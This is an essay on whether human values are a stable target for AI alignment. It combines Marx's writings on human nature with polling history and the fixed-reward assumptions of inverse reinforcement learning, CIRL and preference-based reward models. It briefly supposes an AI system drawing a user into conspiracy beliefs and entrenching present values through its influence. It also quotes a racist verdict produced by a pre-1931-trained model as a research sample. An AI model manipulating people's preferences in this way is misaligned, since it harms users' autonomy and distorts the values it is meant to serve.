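# Are human values a fixed target for AI alignment? Marx on human nature, and preferences that change

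## The question, and four things a fixed target can mean

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend or value. In most current methods, engineers collect people's choices and judgements, fit a mathematical function to them, and train a system to score well on that function. This makes sense if what people want stays the same long enough for a system to learn it and then serve it. Karl Marx, writing in the nineteenth century, gave a reason to doubt that it does. He held that the social relations people live in form much of what they are and want, and that those relations change over history. The questions are whether he was right and, if he was, how much of the usual picture of alignment would still hold.

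In 1936 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. Only 18% did. If engineers that year had trained an AI assistant on the majority's judgements and never updated it, it would have advised a wife against taking a job she did not need. By 1969, 55% of Americans approved, so that advice would have reflected a minority view. When YouGov asked again in October 2025, 88% approved. Among Americans aged 65 and older, an age that many grandchildren of the first respondents have now reached, 94% did. Polling methods changed a good deal in ninety years, but hardly enough to explain a gap of seventy points.

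Something close to this assistant exists. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model they trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to converse, and they warn that its output reflects the culture and values of its sources. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, the same twelve unfinished sentences about contested conduct, such as a married woman having a paying job. Each model had to complete the sentences with a verdict and a reason, and the two gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completion on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

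The ten-out-of-twelve result needs careful interpretation. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial runs until they restricted it to two options. Talkie's verdicts matched majority opinion in the oldest available poll on only five of the eight questions that came from Gallup. A written archive does not represent a whole population, and Levine and colleagues introduced some modern influence by using a 2026 model as a judge during training. Still, Talkie is not an isolated case. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a similar system with an earlier cut-off, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers Polish text from before 1918, reports from a handful of samples that such a model reproduces "the period's prejudices along with its language".

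### Preferences, functions and learning

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. If a woman would rather take a job than stay at home, the date is as much a part of that preference as her identity is. A utility function represents such rankings with numbers, giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If $u(\text{job}) = 2$ and $u(\text{home}) = 1$, she prefers the job. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a family of theorems, the best known by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

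Value learning is the attempt to infer, from human behaviour or feedback, what an AI system should pursue. It usually produces a reward function, the numerical score that engineers train the system to maximise. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will pick. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that this second model learns from a static dataset and then stays fixed while engineers use it to train the assistant. The score therefore carries no record of when people made the judgements behind it.

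What the AI is supposed to learn also matters. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, their preferences (those their behaviour reveals, or those they would have with full information), their interests, or their values. These can change at different speeds. Gabriel thinks most people accept certain core elements of well-being, such as health, shelter and education, with some variation across time and place. An assistant from 1936 that tracked a wife's interests might therefore have aged better than one that tracked her neighbours' approval, though someone in 1936 would still have had to decide what her interests were.

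Economists call preferences endogenous when the institutions meant to serve them also produce or alter them. For example, a school might prepare girls only for housekeeping and then justify its timetable by the number of girls who sign up for housekeeping. The girls' preferences are real, but they give the timetable little independent support. An AI system can be in the same position as the school if the people whose wishes it learns have picked up some of those wishes from it.

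### Marx, social relations and the mode of production

Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher, journalist and revolutionary, and the best-known critic of capitalism. He used "social relations" to mean, roughly, the ties of work, property, class, family and power in which people live. A mode of production is the way a society produces what it lives on. It consists of the productive forces (land and technology, and the strength and knowledge of the people who use them) and the relations of ownership and control under which those people work. For example, a serf owes labour or produce to a lord, while a wage worker owns no workshop and sells working time to someone who does. On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) sets out most fully, the productive forces explain a society's economic structure, and that structure explains its law, its politics and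 much of its morality. Many scholars reject this reading, according to the entry.

In the sixth of his *Theses on Feuerbach*, notes he made in 1845, Marx denied that the human essence is an abstraction inherent in each individual. He also wrote, in a letter quoted in Kamenka's *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism* (1962), that particular stages in the development of production bring "a corresponding organisation of the family and of the ranks and classes".

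Marx died fifty-three years before Gallup's poll, so we can only infer what he would have made of it. A reader who follows Marx would probably notice that the question assumes employers, wages, and a household that lives on the husband's pay. It would hardly have made sense on a farm that fed itself, where husband and wife both worked. If so, the mode of production shaped the option people were ranking as well as how they ranked it.

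### Four senses of "fixed"

Writers on alignment now often say that human values are not fixed, but they mean different things by it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, say that values are "neither fixed nor universal", meaning that they vary by time and place. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the object of alignment as "neither fixed nor exogenous", meaning that it changes over time and that AI can influence it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that alignment with human rewards assumes that preferences are "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, comes closest to a full list: human values vary across groups, change over time, may respond to AI, and define no unique target.

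Pulling these apart gives four separate claims. The notation is a reconstruction and comes from none of these works. Let $U(s, t, a)$ be the set of utility functions that correctly describe what a typical member of society $s$ wants at time $t$, when an AI system has behaved in way $a$ up to then. The target is

- constant over time if $U$ does not vary with $t$;
- shared across societies if $U$ does not vary with $s$;
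- independent of the AI's actions if $U$ does not vary with $a$;
- determinate if $U$ contains exactly one function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

A fixed target in the full sense has all four properties. None of them guarantees the others, and a few small cases show why.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthy and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant had no part in her change of mind, her preferences are independent of the AI and may be definite on each occasion, but they are not constant.

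One can often redescribe a change in values as no change at all, though. George Gallup suggested, according to Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, that the Depression had lowered approval of working wives in 1936, when they would have competed with men for scarce jobs. Perhaps some respondents held the same rule throughout, that every household should have a wage before any household has two, and applied it to different facts. That is a fair explanation where it fits. But a theorist could go further and count a person's whole state of mind as one of those facts, and then no change of heart would ever count as a change in values. Carroll and colleagues consider this move and answer that someone must still decide which state of mind to judge by. So "constant" should mean that people rank the same options the same way when the facts outside their minds are the same.

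A target can be constant without being shared. Two religious communities, for example, may keep different dietary laws for a thousand years. A target can also be shared but change over time, as it would have if every country had moved from 18% to 88% together. Actual societies did not move together. *Sexism in the USA*, a blog post on the history of American attitudes, reports that 54% of Pakistani men today support women's employment, compared with 20% of American men in 1940. Those figures don't settle whether the two countries differ permanently or are at different stages of the same change. They also show that the "typical member" of a society is a rough idea, since a large minority in each case disagreed with the rest.

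Independence fails in another example from Carroll and colleagues. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would continue to if left alone. If an AI system shows him such material, he comes to believe it and wants more. His preferences are constant without the system's influence, but they still depend on what the system does.

When independence fails, values can look constant. Suppose half the households in America had consulted the 1936 assistant every day. Approval in 1969 might then have been well below 55%, and the engineers might have counted it a success that their function still fitted the public. This is lock-in, where present values persist because of the system that learned them. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as the characteristic risk of alignment methods that do not adapt. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, fear that assistants trained on present-day judgements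 will entrench moral blind spots that nobody has noticed yet.

A target can be constant, shared and independent of AI without being determinate. A daughter might have to choose between nursing her father at home and taking a post abroad. She ranks neither above the other, but she is not indifferent either. If she were, a slightly higher salary would make her prefer the post, and it doesn't. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function represents them. This could be true of her all her life, and of people in every society, even without any AI to influence them.

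Better evidence could not settle the daughter's choice, because she has no definite ranking of her options. Her case is easy to confuse with one where a ranking exists but the evidence is too thin to identify it. Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. A wife who stayed at home in 1936, for example, may have preferred it, feared the neighbours, or found that no employer nearby would hire a married woman. She may still have had a definite ranking, and better evidence could settle what she wanted.

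### If Marx is right, which of the four fail?

The question is conditional, and under its assumption some of the four properties can hold while others fail. Marx had no occasion to discuss utility functions, so what follows is inference from his general claim.

Of the four meanings, constancy is the most open to challenge. If social relations form people's values and those relations change, then values change too, at least over the same period. How much this matters in practice depends on how fast values change. A shift that takes a century poses little problem for an assistant that its makers retrain every year, unless the assistant's own influence holds the shift back.

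On Marx's view, values are not shared if societies with different social relations exist side by side. But if one mode of production spread over the whole world, his view would lead us to expect values to converge, even as they kept changing.

The claim about social relations does not by itself threaten independence. To do that, it needs the further premise that AI systems alter the relations in which people live, for instance by changing who works, for whom and on what terms. That premise is plausible, but it requires evidence about AI. Bob's case does not depend on Marx, because a system that can talk a person into a belief threatens independence whatever one thinks about modes of production.

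Determinacy has the least to do with Marx, since a society might shape its members' values and still leave each of them with a definite ranking. If his account threatens determinacy, it probably does so through class. Where owners and workers want opposing things, each person may have a utility function while the society has none, or has several with no neutral way to choose among them.

We also can't infer from a change in preferences that economic life has changed. Alice gave up her diet without any revolution in property relations, and a swing in the polls doesn't prove that economic life caused it.

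Finally, the answer depends a good deal on how much of human nature Marx thought could change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mature writings affirm both constant and variable elements. People everywhere need food, shelter and company, but what counts as a decent meal or a proper marriage differs from one society to another. If that is his view, a target defined by basic needs might stay fixed while one defined by approvals and disapprovals changes. For example, the man who said no to Gallup in 1936 and the granddaughter who said yes to YouGov may both have wanted a secure household.

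## What Marx wrote about human nature

Marx never wrote a treatise on human nature, so readers have to piece his view together from remarks he made over twenty-three years, usually while arguing with someone else. Of the six texts that matter most, he published only two as finished books, *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) and the first volume of *Capital* (1867). The other four are notes and drafts, which are good evidence of what he thought when he wrote them but weaker evidence of what he would have defended in print.

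### Species-being and social relations, 1844–1846

The earliest text, the *Economic & Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, concerns work. Marx wrote it between April and August of that year, and it was first published in 1932. He describes the human being as a "species-being", by which he means roughly a creature that can make its own life, and the life of its kind, an object of thought and will. A bee builds a hive because it needs one, and it does not reflect on what it is doing. People can decide what to build, they make things even when they need nothing, and they care whether the result is beautiful. Marx concludes that "free, conscious activity" is the character of the human species, and he does not limit this claim to any time or place.

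The worker in a capitalist factory still has this nature, on Marx's account, but cannot live by it. Work has become a way to stay alive. The worker feels free only in activities such as eating and drinking, and avoids labour "like the plague" when nothing compels it. Marx calls this condition estrangement, or alienation, and uses it both to describe society and as a standard for criticising it. Estrangement also makes it harder to learn about human nature by watching people. An observer in a mill town might find, correctly, that the workers preferred an hour in the tavern to an hour at the loom. If the observer concluded that human beings dislike making things, Marx would probably have replied that this preference was the effect of one way of organising work.

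A year later Marx seemed to take much of this back. The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach had argued in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841) that God is the human essence, which people imagine as a separate being and worship. Marx accepted a good deal of that, but he objected that Feuerbach treated the essence as a set of identical attributes that each person has separately. In the sixth of his *Theses on Feuerbach*, he wrote of the human essence: "In its reality it is the ensemble of the social relations." Because Feuerbach missed this, Marx continued, he had to leave history out and start from an isolated individual. The seventh thesis adds that this individual "belongs to a particular form of society".

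The sentence about the ensemble is hard to interpret. In *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* (2012), Balibar points out that the German *Wesen* can mean "being" as well as "essence", and that *ein menschliches Wesen* is an ordinary phrase for a human being. He also connects *Wirklichkeit*, "reality", with the verb *wirken*, to work or have an effect, and takes Marx to mean a process in which something becomes actual. The thesis can therefore be read in at least two ways. It may define human nature as the social relations of the day, so that human nature changes whenever they do. Or it may describe what human nature amounts to in practice, meaning that people have general capacities and needs, but what becomes of these depends on the social relations in which people live. The wording alone doesn't settle which reading is right, and Marx apparently never meant to publish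 the text.

In the third thesis, Marx criticizes a different mistake. Some materialists held that people are products of their circumstances and upbringing, so a reformer who changes the circumstances will change the people. The version of the *Theses* that Engels edited for publication in 1888 gives the example of Robert Owen, a British mill owner who tried to improve his workers by improving their surroundings. Marx accepts that circumstances form people, but objects that people also change circumstances and that "the educator must himself be educated". A theory that leaves this out has to divide society into people who shape others and people who are shaped. Marx's own wording linked the changing of circumstances with "human activity or self-changing". Engels dropped "or self-changing", which shows that Marx thought people take part in shaping themselves. Engineers who choose which judgements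 an AI system should learn from are in Owen's position, because circumstances also formed their sense of what a good judgement is.

In 1845 and 1846 Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels worked out these ideas at length in *The German Ideology*. They begin with living individuals and their "physical organisation", meaning bodies that have to eat. People start to distinguish themselves from animals when they produce what they live on. How they produce it becomes a whole way of life, and Marx and Engels conclude: "The nature of individuals thus depends on the material conditions determining their production." Their argument still starts from a bodily need that no mode of production created, although this sentence is easy to quote in support of the view that Marx believed in no constant human nature.

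Marx and Engels also held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that satisfying needs creates new ones, both material and social. They called this the first historical act. Suppose a family learns to keep sheep because it is cold. It now needs shears, pasture and somebody to watch the flock at night, and it may later want a market for the spare wool. It had none of these wants before it kept sheep. If needs grow in this way, no complete list of them could hold for all time, even though the family's need for warmth remains.

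Their most explicit statement about which wants can change comes later in the same manuscripts, in an attack on Max Stirner, a German philosopher who celebrated the self-interested individual. Stirner had complained that desires become "fixed" and rule the person who has them. "Fixed" here means dominant, and a desire can last throughout a person's life without dominating it. Marx and Engels reply that whether a desire becomes fixed depends on circumstances. A man who eats regularly can think about other things, but the desire to eat takes over a man who cannot fill his stomach. In a passage they crossed out, they divide desires into two groups. Some "exist under all relations, and only change their form and direction" as society changes. Others arise in only one kind of society, and a communist society would remove the conditions that keep them alive. In the next paragraph, also deleted,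 they mention sex and regular meals as things nobody can stop wanting by an effort of will.

We don't know why they struck the passage out. They may have doubted it, or they may have noticed that it had strayed from the subject of Stirner. The passage isn't enough to support an interpretation by itself. But they kept a remark, quoted by Sève (1974) in *Man in Marxist Theory*, that the worker cannot satisfy "even the needs that he has in common with other people", and Marx returned to the distinction between general and historical needs in later work that he did publish.

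### From Proudhon's competition to Bentham's shopkeeper

Marx's plainest statement that human nature changes is in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, his book against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Proudhon thought that competition was "a necessity of the human soul", and that society could regulate it but never abolish it. Marx imagines him objecting that life without competition would require our nature to change as it never has before. Marx replies that Proudhon has failed to see that history consists of "a continuous transformation of human nature".

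Taken by itself, this seems to mean that everything about human beings is always changing, but Marx needed a much narrower claim to refute Proudhon. Proudhon had mistaken a habit of modern traders for a permanent trait, so Marx only had to show that this one trait had a history. His argument shows about that much. He writes that the French established competition in the eighteenth century because of needs they had then, and that other needs could lead them to get rid of it. This does not show that hunger has a history in the same sense.

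Marx also did not think that anyone could transform human nature at will. He mocks the idea of abolishing competition by decree, arguing that nations would first have to change the conditions of their industrial and political life from top to bottom, "and consequently their whole manner of being". Something can be a product of history and still be very hard to change. In the same book, Marx accuses economists of treating feudal institutions as artificial and their own as natural, as if "there has been history, but there is no longer any". That error is easy to make in good faith, because people's own wants rarely feel specific to their period.

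Ten years later Marx returned to needs in the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks in which he prepared his mature economics. Musto's *History, Production and Method in the '1857 Introduction'* reports that he spent barely a week on this introduction and stresses how provisional it is. Marx writes there that "Hunger is hunger", but that the hunger of someone who eats cooked meat with a knife and fork differs from that of someone who tears at raw meat with hands and teeth.

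The person with the knife and fork would probably push away raw meat, even if he had eaten nothing since breakfast. His ranking of foods therefore differs from that of the person who bolts it down, and the difference goes deeper than manners. After a week without food he might well eat the raw meat, which would show the need they share. Marx seems to have had in mind both the difference in preferences and the shared need.

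Marx writes that production supplies the object of consumption, determines how people use it, and creates the motive to consume it, because people come to want a thing by encountering it. A work of art, for example, creates a public that can enjoy art. He concludes, "Production thus creates the consumer." Consumption also influences production, since producers would have no purpose if nobody needed what they made. Wants that production creates are endogenous preferences, like those of the girls whose school prepared them only for housekeeping.

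The introduction also contains Marx's most careful remarks on what is common to every society. He mocks Adam Smith and David Ricardo for starting their economics with an isolated hunter or fisherman. He argues that the breakdown of feudal society produced this isolated individual, whom they project back to the beginning of history. A human being is an animal that "can individuate itself only in the midst of society". Yet he allows that all epochs of production share some traits, and he calls it a "rational abstraction" to pick these out. He objects to using them to explain a particular epoch. For example, all production requires an instrument, even if it is only a hand, and capital is also an instrument of production. An economist who considers only this can conclude that capital has always existed, because he has left out what makes a tool into capital.

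One could make the same mistake with needs. All people need shelter, and a mortgage is a means of getting it, but it doesn't follow that people in every era want mortgages.

The last of the six texts is a footnote in *Capital Volume One* about Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism. Bentham proposed to judge actions and institutions by how far they promote happiness. Marx replies that to know what is useful for a dog, one must study the nature of dogs, which nobody can deduce from the principle of utility. For people, one must study "human nature in general, and then … human nature as modified in each historical epoch". Marx complains that Bentham did neither, but took the English shopkeeper for the normal man and applied that measure "to past, present, and future".

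Marx came closer here than anywhere else to the idea of a fixed target. He complained that Bentham learned what was useful from one class in one country and then treated it as constant over time and shared by everyone. The same objection would apply to an engineer who fits a reward function to the judgements of this year's paid raters and keeps using it in other countries and later decades. But the first half of Marx's instruction, to study human nature in general, matters as much as the second. That instruction would make no sense if he thought there was no such thing.

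Other passages in *Capital* also suggest that human nature has constant features. *Essence and Alienation* (Byron, 2016) collects several of them. Marx calls useful labour a condition of human existence "independent of all forms of society". He writes that even the worst architect differs from the best of bees, because the architect has the building in mind before it exists. In the third volume, which Engels published after Marx's death, Marx expects people to wrestle with nature to meet their wants under every mode of production, and he hopes they will one day do so in conditions worthy of their human nature. But he also writes that by acting on the world and changing it, the worker "simultaneously changes his own nature", which seems to suggest that human nature is not constant.

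### How a way of producing is supposed to change what people want

Across these texts Marx describes a chain of causes, though he never sets it all out in one place. The shortest version is in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, where he writes that when people acquire new productive forces, they change their mode of production and with it all their social relations, and then produce ideas "in conformity with their social relations". An example in the same book, from the English textile industry, makes the chain easier to follow. The arrangement into steps is a reconstruction.

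1. **New productive forces.** Before machinery, most spinners and weavers were peasants, and a single family might do both jobs. Then came machines and steam.
2. **A new mode of production.** Manufacturing separated from farming, and spinning from weaving. A spinner could now live in England while the weaver who used the thread lived in the East Indies.
3. **New social relations.** Large-scale industry gathered crowds of strangers in one place, where they competed with one another for work and faced the same employers.
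4. **New needs.** The workers combined to keep up their wages. After a while, to the amazement of English economists, they were giving up a good part of those wages to keep their associations going.
5. **New ideas.** People came to think of the relations they lived in as natural. Proudhon's belief that competition is a necessity of the soul would be an example.
6. **Further change.** People with new needs and ideas set about altering their conditions, and the process starts again.

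The fourth step matters most for preferences, and it is the least secure. Marx explains that because the employers were always united, the association became more necessary to the workers than their wages. The workers may have acquired a new want and come to value standing together for its own sake, or they may have wanted money all along and given up some of it now to protect the rest later. We can't tell which from the economists' amazement. Marx's argument fits the second account fairly well, though he clearly thought the struggle was also turning a crowd of strangers into people who thought of themselves as a class.

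Marx says little about how social relations shape what a person wants. Children might copy their parents, people might stop wanting what they can't have, or employers and neighbours might reward some attitudes and punish others. Each of these would make wants match social relations, but they differ in how fast wants would change and whether they would change back. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx suggests that people come to want things by perceiving them, but this explains a taste for paintings better than a belief about whether wives should have jobs. His account is therefore a hypothesis that lacks a mechanism linking social relations to wants, and only studies of actual people could supply one.

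It is also unclear how strict Marx thought these links were. He wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. It is more sensible to read this as a vivid illustration than as a literal claim, which would be false because people ground grain by hand in many societies that had no feudal lords. His other verbs range from "determines" to "corresponds", so they don't settle the question. He also gives no rate of change. The chain concerns what typical members of a class come to want, so a mill owner's son who joins the strikers does not refute it.

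### Four readings of the same passages

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether Marx had a theory of human nature. Byron reports that in 1983 the political theorist Norman Geras listed nine prominent writers, including Kamenka, who denied that Marx had one.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser took the most radical position. He argued that Marx broke with his early philosophy in 1845 and gave up the concept of a human essence. His best evidence is the sixth thesis. On Balibar's account of his reading, the words "in its reality" direct the reader away from the essence of man and towards the analysis of social relations. *The German Ideology* also supports him, since Marx and Engels criticise Feuerbach there for stopping at the abstraction "Man" and never reaching actual men and women. The topic also fades from Marx's later writing. Sève found at most four or five remarks against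 philosophical humanism in almost 1,200 pages that Marx wrote between 1857 and 1859.

Sève, also a French Marxist, thought Althusser had drawn the wrong conclusion. In Sève's reading, Marx stopped arguing about abstract Man because he considered the argument won, and he had replaced that concept with the individual as a product of history and society. Sève cites a letter of December 1846 in which Marx equates people's social history with "the history of their individual development", which suggests that Marx had not lost interest in individuals.

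The dates are an even bigger problem for Althusser's claim that Marx gave up the concept of human nature in 1845. Marx wrote in 1847 that history transforms human nature, and in an 1867 footnote he said that Bentham needed to study human nature in general. A defender of Althusser could answer that the first remark is a jibe at Proudhon, that the second is an aside, and that Marx's theory of capitalism doesn't depend on either. This answer has some merit, but it shows only that Marx's economics doesn't require the concept, not that he had stopped believing in human nature.

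Historicists accept that people have a human nature but think it varies. Byron, who disagrees with them, names Sean Sayers and Paul D'Amato as defenders of this view. By his account, they hold that human nature differs under slavery, feudalism and capitalism, and could even differ between classes in the same society. They can quote the sentence against Proudhon, the sentence from *The German Ideology* about the nature of individuals, and the passage in *Capital* about the worker who changes his own nature. Together these make a strong case that Marx thought people change deeply, and not only in their fashions in food and clothing.

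This does not easily support the claim that nothing stays the same. Transforming something usually leaves part of it intact, as when a builder transforms a barn into a house. Historicists also have to explain the phrase "human nature in general". They could probably do this best by borrowing from the *Grundrisse*, though Byron does not credit them with this argument. Human nature in general might be like production in general, a set of common traits that we find by comparing societies but that cannot explain any particular society. This reading would fit Marx's method well, but historicists who adopt it concede that there are common traits. The remaining disagreement is about how much those traits explain.

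That brings historicists close to a third reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Geras and the philosopher John McMurtry, that Marx believed human nature has both constant and variable elements. The footnote on Bentham is the best evidence for this reading because it includes both elements in one sentence, in a book Marx published when he was nearly fifty. The deleted passage about two kinds of desire and the two hungers of the *Grundrisse* also fit. According to the encyclopedia, the needs that a good society would have to meet on Marx's account start with food, warmth, shelter, exercise, hygiene and sex, and extend to recreation, culture, emotional satisfaction, beauty, fulfilling work and community.

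The longer this list gets, the more it reads like the tastes of an educated nineteenth-century European. Marx made a similar objection to Bentham, who he said treated the modern shopkeeper as the normal human being. Feudal peasants clearly needed warmth, but it is much less certain that they needed fulfilling work and were worse off without it even if they never missed it. Evidence that Marx believed this doesn't support the claim itself.

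Byron thinks Geras and his allies were right to find a constant nature in Marx but never said what it was. He defines human nature as what belongs to human beings alone. This excludes hunger and leaves the capacity for free, conscious and creative production that serves other people. He traces this idea from the 1844 manuscripts to the passage on the architect in *Capital*, and reconciles it with the sixth thesis by distinguishing the enduring nature from its expression. The capacity stays the same, but society can help it flourish or damage it. Byron's main argument is that people can be alienated only from something that lasts. If factory life had wholly made workers what they are, it could not estrange them from themselves.

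The argument explains why Marx kept returning to the subject, and Byron is right about how much the late passages resemble the early ones. But a historicist could reply that people might be alienated from wants and powers that history itself has given them. To deal with the worker who "changes his own nature", Byron has to distinguish a person's nature from his human nature. He compares the change to a switch from wanting tomatoes to wanting salmon, which seems too slight for what Marx is describing. And if one nature can have any number of expressions, it is hard to imagine what would count as a change of nature, just as it is when a person's whole state of mind is counted among the circumstances.

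The reading of Geras and McMurtry requires the least special pleading of the four. It can include Byron's capacity for planned and social production as one of the constant elements, and it can accommodate most of what the historicists say about change. Which elements are constant and which are variable remains an open question.

### A strong claim and a moderate one

The idea that Marx makes human values a moving target has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, nothing in human nature is constant, and every need, want and capacity can differ from one form of society to another. In the moderate version, people everywhere share some bodily needs and general capacities, but social relations shape the form those needs take, create many further wants, and shape people's ideas of what is right.

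Marx's texts give the strong form only weak support. To attribute it to him, a reader has to treat two polemical sentences, the sixth thesis and the retort to Proudhon, as complete theories and ignore what he wrote about needs and labour before and after them. The moderate form has good support. It is consistent with his drafts from the 1840s and the 1850s, it easily explains the retort to Proudhon, and Marx committed himself to it in print in the note on Bentham. Someone might still argue that the strong form is true, but should not cite Marx as an authority for it.

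The table below shows what can change under each form. The division in the right-hand column is an interpretation that follows the passages above as closely as possible.

| Part of human nature | Strong form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs, such as food, warmth and sex | Changeable | Constant |
| The form these needs take, and what people will accept as meeting them | Changeable | Changeable |
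| The capacity to plan work and make things for others | Changeable | Constant, though a society can stunt it |
| Needs for company, culture and fulfilling work | Changeable | Probably constant in outline, changeable in content |
| Wants that arise in one kind of society, such as the wish to outdo competitors for profit | Changeable | Changeable, and may disappear |
| Moral and political ideas | Changeable | Changeable |

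For someone designing an AI system, the two columns differ less than one might expect. Most of people's choices, and most of the judgements they give to pollsters, belong in rows that are changeable on either view. The constant needs are real, but they are too general to settle much. Everybody in 1936 needed food and shelter, but that did not settle whether a married woman should take a job. A designer who used only the constant needs would have a fixed target but could rank very few options with it.

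If the strong view were true, nothing in human nature would limit what a society, or an AI system with enough influence, could make people want. They might become content with hunger, or with having every decision made for them, and they would then have no unmet needs. On the moderate view, some needs would persist, and a person whose stated preferences no longer reflected them would still be going without something. But Marx gives no test for identifying these needs. In the passage they crossed out, he and Engels wrote that only practice could show which desires a new society would merely alter and which it would eliminate.

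## What value-learning methods assume about human values

Researchers can unintentionally repeat Bentham's mistake about the English shopkeeper when they use a value-learning method, because its mathematics may not represent when people held the values it describes. They have developed three main ways to turn what people want into something a machine can act on. They can infer it from behaviour, make the inference part of a game between a person and a robot, or fit a score to people's comparisons. Engineers who train language models now mostly use comparisons, but the assumption that values are stable is easiest to see in the oldest method, inference from behaviour.

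### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell published in 2000, set out the problem and some early solutions. At each step $t$ a person is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The observer assumes that the person acts optimally, so that no other way of acting would earn a larger total

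$$\sum_t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and looks for a function $R$ that makes this true. The states and actions have a time subscript, but $R$ does not. The method therefore explains everything the person does, from the first observation to the last, by the same function.

Suppose a man eats in the same canteen every workday for twenty years. For the first ten years he orders beef, and for the next ten he orders lentils, though the menu and prices stay the same. If his choices were optimal under a single $R$, the first decade implies that $R(\text{beef})$ is at least as large as $R(\text{lentils})$, and the second implies the reverse, so the two must be equal. The method's assumption therefore implies that he never cared which he ate, although on any given day he might have cared a lot.

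Later versions allow people to make mistakes. In the most common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is its expected utility. If $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person chooses the best option more reliably. This doesn't help with the canteen, because half the man's meals were beef. The best fit again gives the two dishes equal utility, or else sets $\beta$ to zero, so a man who became a vegetarian gets the same fit as one who tosses a coin every lunchtime.

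### A robot that has to learn what a person wants

Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in the older method of having a robot watch people and copy their rewards. First, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should not want coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that the owner makes coffee as efficiently as possible, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would slow down and show the robot where the spare beans are.

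They proposed a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. In their example, the two make office supplies, and $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta) q, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

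The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A human with $\theta = 0.52$ likes paperclips very slightly more. If she worked alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips will probably infer that she clearly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.04 now to gain 3.2 later, a kind of teaching that the older method leaves out.

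The formal definition describes $\theta$ as one of a set of "possible static reward parameters", and its value is drawn once, before anyone moves. Suppose instead that a human with $\theta = 0.2$ makes two staples, and that her $\theta$ has become 0.8 by the time the robot acts. The robot makes 90 staples. These would have been worth 72 to her earlier but are now worth 18, whereas 90 paperclips would now be worth 72. The rules of the game exclude this case. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants is an advantage over a machine that is sure of a wrong objective, but the robot still assumes that what she wants is constant. The longer it watches her, the more certain it becomes of one value, and the more new evidence it would need to change its estimate.

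Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a good technical reason to keep $\theta$ fixed. A problem in which two players hold private information is extremely hard to solve in general. In their game, the only private information is what the human learns about $\theta$ at the start, which lets them reduce the two-player problem to a much easier one with a single decision-maker. If $\theta$ could drift, the human would keep acquiring private information, and the reduction would not apply as it stands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have made this choice without any view on whether human nature changes through history. Carroll and colleagues later built models in which the reward parameter can change.

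### Fitting a score to comparisons

Most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few could steer a simulated robot through one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that uses such judgements. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their choices, and the robot trained to maximise that reward. As it trained, people compared clips of its new attempts. The robot learned to backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

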